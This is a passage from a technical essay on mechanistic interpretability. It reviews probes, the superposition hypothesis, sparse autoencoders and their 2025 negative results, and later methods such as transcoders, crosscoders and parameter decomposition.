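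Linear probes do find directions in large models, but Garg's baselines show that the text alone explains much of the result in some famous examples. One team used probes to read the locations of places around the world from Llama 2's activations. The spelling of the names alone accounts for 61 per cent of the variation, and the probes explain about two-thirds to three-quarters of the rest. For places within New York City, the probes do no better than the spelling. Probes for whether a statement is true did well on kinds of statement they had not trained on, where a baseline using only the wording was no better than chance. Probes for a user's age or education did about as well as a simple count of words and phrases in the conversation, so it is unclear whether the model represents these things at all.

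Modular addition offers the most direct comparison, because ordinary questions to language models also involve it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out what month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. It arranges the months in a circle but does not rotate that circle to find the answer, which had been the natural guess because small networks add by rotating circles.

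They showed this by moving activations from the months question into the prompt for an ordinary sum. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. For many questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still worked out the correct total of 30 but failed to turn it into a month.

Part of the small-network result carried over, since the model also adds with circles. These circles repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the word "August", but where the model combines the two numbers, they found none until several layers after the addition. Someone who saw the circle at "August" and assumed that the model used the small network's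 method would therefore have been wrong about how it adds.

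## Superposition and the prediction behind sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study how models represent Othello boards, weekdays and sums know in advance which features to look for. Nobody has a list of features for most of what a language model represents. Researchers could compile one by examining individual neurons if each responded to a single feature, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, a sparse autoencoder should be able to separate the overlapping features.

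### Room for more features than dimensions

A layer of 4,096 neurons has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, because that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √4,096, or 1/64, which puts them within about a degree of a right angle.

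When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it, even slightly, looks faintly active too. Researchers call this interference. It does little harm when few features are active at once, but it adds up when many are. The hypothesis therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. This is plausible for language, since hardly any sentences mention a given bridge or physicist. Mathematicians already knew from work on compressed sensing that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one, provided that most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

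### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features as one point on a flat sheet and then read them back. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). Their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, so any two overlap by −0.5. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

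| Features present | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network could instead give two of the features a dimension each, ignore the third and always guess its average. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average errors are:

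triangle: 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

ignoring one feature: *p* − *p*²

The two errors are equal when *p* is one third. The triangle does worse when each feature is present half the time (0.56 against 0.25) and much better when each is present a tenth of the time (0.017 against 0.09). Without ReLU, the readings of −0.5 would remain as errors and the triangle would never be the better choice.

### The toy models

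Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether small networks would find such arrangements through training alone. Their networks squeezed a list of invented features, *x*, into a shorter list, *h*, and then tried to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction the network gives to one feature. *W*ᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants learned in training. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared errors, weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned to each feature.

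With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At a sparsity of 80 per cent it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The shifts between arrangements were often abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compared them to phase changes such as freezing.

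They then gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what share of a dimension each stored feature received. For directions of equal length, the share is 1 divided by the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. In the triangle, that is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The shares clustered at a few such fractions, each of which belonged to a geometric figure:

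| Arrangement | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably due partly to their model's simplicity. The network tended to make features perpendicular if they often occurred together, and it put features that never occurred together in opposite directions.

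A further experiment showed that networks can also compute with overlapping features. A layer of 40 neurons learned to calculate the absolute values of 100 numbers. As non-zero values became rarer, the layer went from one number per neuron to a mixture of single-purpose and shared neurons, and finally to shared neurons only. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the main results on storing features, though Redwood found that the boundaries between regimes depended on the activation function. The experiments show that superposition can happen and when it helps. But the experimenters used sparse features and gave the networks fewer dimensions than features, so the results do not show that real networks meet the same conditions.

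### What the hypothesis implied for real networks

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer. This fits the toy model, but they knew it beforehand. Other implications were riskier:

- A method that searches a layer's activations for a large dictionary of sparse directions should find more interpretable features than there are neurons. The dictionary might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer.
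- It should be possible to train a network without superposition, probably at some cost in performance, and its neurons would then correspond to single features.
- Mixture-of-experts models, such as the one Goodfire later studied, should have less superposition, because they can afford more neurons.
- Networks that are hard to fool with tiny changes to their input should be easier to interpret. In the toy models, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

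The second expectation failed. Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the same people, trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues explained why with a single neuron that either fires or does not. Suppose exactly one of four equally likely features is present at a time, and it determines the next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, it identifies that feature exactly but leaves three possibilities when it does not fire, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two features, two possibilities always remain, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. They gave up on this way of making networks readable and turned to dictionary learning. Their result also weakened the original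 case for superposition, because it showed another way for polysemantic neurons to arise.

The third expectation matters for the 2026 argument over neurons because a believer in superposition would have expected Goodfire to find readable neurons in a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata's preliminary audit of an ordinary Qwen model is therefore harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than Goodfire's result.

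### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method, called sparse dictionary learning, came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that would let a computer rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph by adding up a few of them. The patterns they found were mostly short edges at different positions and angles, much like those that excite neurons in the first visual area of the brain. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* recounts that the method was standard in neuroscience long before interpretability researchers adopted it.

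A sparse autoencoder is a simple, fast version. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that more powerful methods might extract features that the network itself had no means of reading. For activations *x*, the autoencoder first calculates how active each feature in its dictionary is, and then rebuilds the activations from the features' directions:

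*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *f*ᵢ is the activity of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *e*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ and *b* are further numbers learned in training. The later version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimises this loss:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ. The penalty multiplies each *f* by the length of its direction *d*, so making *f* smaller and *d* proportionally longer doesn't reduce it. If λ is zero, a large dictionary can copy the activations almost perfectly with a meaningless mixture of hundreds of directions. A large λ leaves only a few features active at a time but makes the copy poor.

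The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. For a single feature of true strength *a*, the recorded strength *f* that minimizes (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is *a* − λ/2. With λ = 2, the autoencoder records a strength of 10 as 9, and anything weaker than 1 as 0. Researchers call this shrinkage, and had proposed several fixes by 2024.

The loss neither rewards directions that people can understand nor refers to the model's output. If the directions turn out to be readable, or if changing one has the effect its description suggests, that result is novel in Zahar's sense because the researchers did not build it in.

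### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a study of small open models. They had one language model describe each direction from examples of text that activated it, then measured how well another model could predict the direction's activity from the description. Dictionary features scored better on average than neurons, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods.

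In October, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion sets of activations. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the cases in which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those in which it was strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that behaved most like it responded to a mixture of other languages, so someone looking only at neurons would have missed the feature. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first Arabic feature.

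The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To assess typical ones, a team member rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher.

Many people doubted that the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models, using activations from its middle layer. They trained three dictionaries:

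| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predicted their activity on new text. On this test, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. For 82 per cent of the features tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

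The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest natural value, an extreme intervention, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

A feature for errors in computer code gives more precise evidence. It responded to bugs in three programming languages and to divisions by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team artificially raised its activation, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they set it far below zero, Claude gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. The team had inferred the feature's meaning only from the texts that activated it, so these effects could easily have failed to appear.

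The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

### What rival accounts would have predicted

These results support the claim that sparse directions are meaningful and affect what a model does. It is less clear that they support superposition, because other accounts of the same networks lead to similar expectations:

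| Account | Are dictionary directions more readable than neurons? | Are there more features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | Yes |
| The features fit in the space but do not line up with the neurons | Yes | No |
| The dictionary picks up patterns in the text that any network would pass on | Yes | No particular number |
| Neurons merge related things, as Cammarata later argued | Hardly | No |

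The ratings are evidence against only the last of these, and later work found neurons more useful than the ratings suggest. The third account deserves attention because Olshausen and Field found readable parts in photographs that no network had processed, since natural scenes contain edges. Text also has sparse structure, so a dictionary might find topics in it whatever the network had learned. Bricken and colleagues recognised this danger, which is one reason they tested whether the features affected the output. Those tests show that the model uses the information, but it could do so whether or not its features overlap.

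The number of features ought to distinguish superposition from the second account, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Getting 34 million features from a dictionary with 34 million places is therefore not evidence that the model has that many, and many of the extra features are narrower versions of ones in the smaller dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for New York State. A separate New York City feature in a bigger dictionary would then be a new label for that combination. To show that there are more features than dimensions, researchers would have to rule out that the extra ones are such combinations.

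The comparison by Cunningham's team comes closer to a test. The two statistical methods cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, but one of them, independent component analysis, looks for separate sources. If there were no more features than dimensions, and the features merely failed to line up with the neurons, it should have done well. Its lower scores are some evidence for superposition, though it also differs from sparse autoencoders in other ways.

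### Checking the toy model's numbers in large models

A quantitative prediction would be harder for rivals to match. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived one in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a slightly altered version of the toy model. When a network of width *m* (the number of dimensions in which it represents a token) stores many more than *m* features, their average squared overlap should be about 1/*m*. Since overlap causes errors, the part of the loss that depends on width should also fall in proportion to 1/*m*. If the network stored only its most frequent features, without overlap, the loss would depend on how common the features were, and with the word frequencies of real language it would fall much more slowly.

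They checked this in four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The squared overlaps did fall roughly as 1/*m*. The loss fell as (1/*m*) to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the toy model's prediction of 1. At that rate, doubling the width would cut the relevant part of the loss to 53 per cent of its previous value instead of 50.

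The match is respectable, but the overlaps prove little. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, and a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens must overlap in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The result for the loss is more informative, since storage without overlap would have given a different figure. But researchers had known for years that loss falls smoothly with size. Wider models are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls about as fast as the loss due to limited width. The test also covers only tokens, which anyone can list, not the hidden concepts that sparse autoencoders are meant to find.

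Templeton and colleagues found another regularity that leads to a forecast. They searched their dictionaries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in the training text. A dictionary with *N* working features had an even chance of containing a concept that appeared slightly less than once in *N* words. Researchers should therefore need about a billion working features to find one for something mentioned once in a billion words. But the dictionaries were trained on text much like Claude's training data, so the regularity may come from how the dictionaries learn rather than from the model. Training dictionaries for the same model on texts with different word frequencies could test this.

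Theoretical work also continued. If features overlap, some of the connections between them must be side effects of the overlap that do nothing useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than one answer at a time, but it again studies toy models.

### When the prediction was made, and who doubted it

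The main prediction was that a sparse dictionary would find more interpretable features than there are neurons. The first three of the five questions can be answered fairly well for this prediction.

1. *What did researchers predict, and when?* The proposal to search for a sparse dictionary was in print in September 2022, a year before the main results. It offered a rough guess at the dictionary's size, a thousand or more times that of the layer, but did not specify how readable the features would be. It was also less new than the date suggests. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that assuming something like superposition had helped earlier researchers find interpretable structure.
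2. *Did others expect otherwise?* They did about scale. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought that every way of dealing with superposition looked very difficult in a large language model, so the success with Claude 3 Sonnet was a real surprise. There was less reason to expect that sparse directions would be no more readable than neurons, given the earlier work.
3. *What did they find?* They found directions that people could describe, many of which changed the output as described, in models ranging from one layer to a commercial product. They did not find out how many features a model has. The evidence is therefore strong for the usefulness of sparse directions as a description and much weaker for superposition as the reason they work.

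## The negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025 and the repairs that followed

If sparse directions are a good description of what a model represents, they should be useful in practice. For instance, someone who wants to flag a certain kind of message could use the matching feature instead of training a classifier. Until 2025, researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how readable their features were. In the first three months of that year, four teams compared them with simpler methods or tested them on random networks, and the autoencoders did worse or no better.

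### Detecting concepts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an attempt to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds. Some of the test prompts wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak (a trick for getting a model to break its rules) that was not in the training data. Others looked harmful but only asked the model to do something innocent with an alarming text, such as repeat it in capitals.

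The team expected an ordinary linear probe to do best on familiar prompts because it can use every number in the activations. But this also lets it pick up accidental patterns. The team expected a probe that uses only a few autoencoder features to be more likely to rely on relevant concepts, such as violence, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe generalized better instead. It scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes using about 20 autoencoder features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

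Some of the loss came from the autoencoder, because a linear probe did slightly worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals. The rest may have arisen because the dictionary missed the relevant concepts, or because "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that a perfect dictionary might have lost too, because the prediction also assumed that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had become less sure of that assumption, but one of them replied that such a large gap was still a bad sign for a tool meant to be useful.

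The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in the data, though the scores don't reflect this. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, since the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

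Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline had made the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they tried five standard kinds of classifier and kept whichever did best on a validation set. They then repeated the selection with autoencoder probes added to the options. With plenty of data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

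They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured readable features. Adding autoencoder probes did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, plain logistic regression (a linear probe) did better on average than the autoencoder probes. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that autoencoders often looked promising until the team found a strong baseline to compare them with. The study does not rule out that autoencoders are useful for tasks other than classification.

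*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes the cause of the failures clearer. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from published labels of autoencoder features, so each had a feature that supposedly detected it. These features scored 0.695 on average at detecting their concepts. The best method scored 0.942. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

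But when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose features using the same examples as the other methods, the autoencoder's score rose to 0.917. That was still below the linear methods and about the same as a classifier that only counts words (0.914). Most of the original gap was therefore due to bad labels, not to a lack of suitable features.

### Steering a model

*AxBench* also tested steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. Another model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

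| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but a practical user has no reason to give it up. The linear probe came last at steering despite being among the best detectors, so a direction that reveals a concept may not be good for producing it. Choosing features with labelled examples did not help with steering either.

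Better labels helped more when they came from a different source. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. This comparison favours the autoencoder, because the LoRA result was measured on *AxBench*'s original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones. But when Jørgensen and Hansen measured only how well the output expressed the concept, most of the gap between features and prompts disappeared, so poor labels had made the features look less useful than they were.

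### Controls with random parts

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights control by training autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated it. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only when they represented each word with new random numbers every time it appeared.

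A random network's activations still carry information about which words it received, as the earlier probe experiments showed, and this alone can make its features readable. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while features from random copies mostly responded to one or a few. The study therefore discredits the readability score as evidence of learning, but it does not show that trained models' features are no better than random ones.

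A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. However, the limit was loose enough that training had room to turn a direction towards a real feature, since a direction could keep an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach an overlap of 0.6 with some direction perpendicular to that point.

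Their experiment with artificial data is easier to interpret, because they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. One type recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common. An autoencoder can thus rebuild its input fairly well from the wrong features. The task was probably harder than the real one, since the number of active features was about 20 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with 3 to 14 per cent in the team's dictionaries for Gemma.

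### What goes wrong inside a dictionary

Researchers had already noticed several faults in the dictionaries. One was shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty lowers the strengths of active features and distorts the proportions between them. If the penalty takes 1 off every strength, features with strengths of 10 and 2 come out as 9 and 1, so the stronger one appears nine times as strong as the other instead of five.

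Feature splitting makes it hard to treat any one dictionary as the list of a model's concepts. In Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude, for example, one San Francisco feature split into 11.

In feature absorption, a broad feature survives but stops responding to some of its own examples. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a clear case in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to inputs beginning with "a", including 96 per cent of those beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature still responded to every "ah" input but to only 24 per cent of the "ab" inputs, so anyone who trusted the label "begins with a" would have missed most of them. A new "ab" feature had taken its place on those inputs, and the new feature's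 direction included part of the direction for "a". A sparsity penalty rewards this because one active feature represents what would otherwise take two.

Some features are also polysemantic, like the neurons they were meant to replace. In one of Peng and colleagues' dictionaries of 4,096 features, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (robots from the *Transformers* films). The largest dictionary had separate features for these.

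### Repairs to the autoencoder

Three designs from 2024 were partly meant to reduce shrinkage. A Gated autoencoder uses separate steps to detect a feature and to estimate its strength, and the sparsity penalty applies only to detection. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets values below a learned threshold to zero, leaves stronger values unchanged and penalises the number of active features instead of their strength. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

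All three rebuild activations better for a given number of active features, which is what their designers set out to improve. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that progress on that measure may be weak evidence that a dictionary is useful. TopK has some further support, because it was the design that recovered 43 per cent of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. When every feature was equally common, it recovered almost all of them, whereas JumpReLU found hardly any.

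JumpReLU and TopK have their own fault: some of their features respond to a large share of all tokens and often make no sense to people. Smith and colleagues traced this to the JumpReLU penalty, which depends only on how often features are active on average. A few features can therefore fire constantly if the others fire rarely enough to keep the average low. Smith and colleagues added a second penalty that grows with the square of a feature's frequency. Most of these features then disappeared, and accuracy fell slightly.

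In the thread where Marks posted his objection, another reader called this penalty ad hoc. The reader argued that the frequent features might be a real part of the model, and that breaking them into rarer ones could raise the readability scores while making the description less accurate. One of the inventors replied that machine learning has a long history of ad hoc training methods that work surprisingly well, and that this is fine if the final evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted the principle but doubted that readability scores measure what people care about. The experiments with random networks and partly random autoencoders support this doubt.

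Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to fix absorption. The first few features in the dictionary have to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. A broad feature therefore cannot leave gaps for narrower ones to fill. Smith and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic, thought this small change had made substantial progress on absorption. But on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the Matryoshka design was one of three that recovered less than a tenth of the features. It found a few more features of moderate frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

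### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, not how the network computes them. A transcoder takes the activations that enter a block of neurons and uses a few features to predict what comes out, so its features describe a step of the computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that these features are also more readable than those of sparse autoencoders, though results from random networks have cast doubt on readability as a measure.

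Transcoders have contributed at least one finding about how a language model works, rather than about dictionaries. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders that span several layers to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active before the line began, and that suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with a different word. They had expected the model to improvise each line and pick a rhyme at the end.

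A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers, so a feature that persists across them appears only once. It can also cover two versions of a model and show which features only one of them has. This second use is new, but shrinkage caused errors here too. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual penalty can hide a feature in one version of a model, so that further training appears to have created it in the other.

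### Mechanisms instead of features

The reasoning behind parameter decomposition, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so that is a natural place to look for them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

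Each piece responds to activations along one direction, *v*, and writes its result along another, *u*. During training, a second network estimates which pieces matter for a given token. The method then switches off the other pieces, fully or partly, in different combinations, and searches for the combination that changes the output most. The output should stay the same for every combination.

This requirement should prevent the method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies and marking only one of them as necessary for each input. If the method did this, some of the copies marked unnecessary would often stay switched on, and together they would push the output too far and in the wrong direction.

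*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced an earlier version of the method in June 2025, suggested that the approach could solve feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by decomposing a language model with 67 million parameters. They varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the number in their main analysis, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders for the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in step with the size of the dictionary.

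This confirms a prediction, though a fairly safe one, because the training procedure penalises splitting. The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The output held up under a short search for damaging combinations but not under a long one. After 160 steps, a measure of the difference between the model's predictions and the original's had risen from 0.8 to 25. The method also rebuilt the output with fewer active parts than ordinary transcoders needed, but it had no clear lead over transcoders that were also trained to reproduce the model's output.

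The method does work on parts of a network that earlier dictionaries handled badly. Many computations in attention layers are spread over several heads, and the method's pieces can span those heads. In one layer, a piece that responds to "it" works with another that responds to forms of "to be" to detect phrases such as "it is". An amateur test, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, retrained the same model through individual pieces. The retraining worked much better with a single piece that responded only to German.

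The forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a related method to a Qwen model with about 8 billion parameters. The method ties each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, because otherwise many different decompositions are possible. In this larger model, the attempt to replace features with mechanisms therefore relies on features again.

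| Repair | Failure it answers | Gain beyond the measure that exposed the failure | Finding that was not its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | Shrinkage | Not clear | Not clear |
| JumpReLU | Shrinkage | Little on artificial data | Not clear |
| TopK | Shrinkage | Recovers more features in artificial data | Not clear |
| Matryoshka | Absorption | Little on artificial data | Not clear |
| Transcoders | Describing activations but not computation | Traces steps inside a model | Rhymes chosen in advance |
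| Crosscoders | Counting one feature again in every layer | Compares versions of a model | Some apparent differences were artefacts |
| Parameter decomposition | Splitting, and computations spread over heads | Allows targeted edits to weights | Specific attention mechanisms, in a small model |

### A theory that predicts stable features

Peng and colleagues kept the method and asked what dictionaries should look like if models have basic features. They assumed that a model represents every text as a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set. They proved that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will still contain the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will add rarer ones. This agrees with what Korznikov's team found in artificial data and presented as a failure.

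The theory has consequences that people who had read about splitting would not have expected:

- Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features did so, in all five larger sizes up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.
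- Very large dictionaries should contain both broad features and their narrower relatives. Recovery of letters, places and species was indeed best at the two largest sizes.

The predictions and the results appeared together, but the theory left less room for adjustment than an explanation written afterwards would have, and the 70 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the view that features only ever get narrower. The third result is weaker than it looks, because the larger dictionaries also used more features at a time. Recovery of the letter "a" fell as dictionaries grew and then rose again, as predicted, but the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use just as many features as the larger ones. This suggests a simpler explanation, that splitting happens because researchers forced dictionaries to be too sparse.

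Stable features also may not come from the model, since a dictionary might keep finding the same topics in the text itself. Repeating the comparison on a network with random weights would help separate the two explanations. It is also not yet known whether the results for embedding models hold for the inner layers of a chatbot.

### Discovery instead of detection

The best-known defence of sparse autoencoders is that the critics tested them on the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that detection and steering both start from a concept someone has already chosen. Many good methods exist for such tasks. They argue that autoencoders are more promising when nobody knows which concept to look for, as when asking what makes people click on a headline. The successes they cite, including Lindsey's work on poetry, are of this kind.

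The paper came out in June 2025, after the main negative results, but the hope was older. One of the DeepMind researchers recalled in the exchange with Marks that people had initially wanted autoencoders to find "unknown unknowns", to represent them crisply and ideally to give a complete account of a model. The DeepMind team had tested the second and third hopes, and the researcher called the first a weaker claim. So the defence keeps the first aim and gives up the other two. By Lakatos's standard, it needs a new success in a comparison that autoencoders could lose.

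Researchers had already made part of that comparison. Finding the stray question marks in DeepMind's data was a discovery in this sense, because nobody had been looking for them. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe, so autoencoders had no clear advantage in this kind of discovery.

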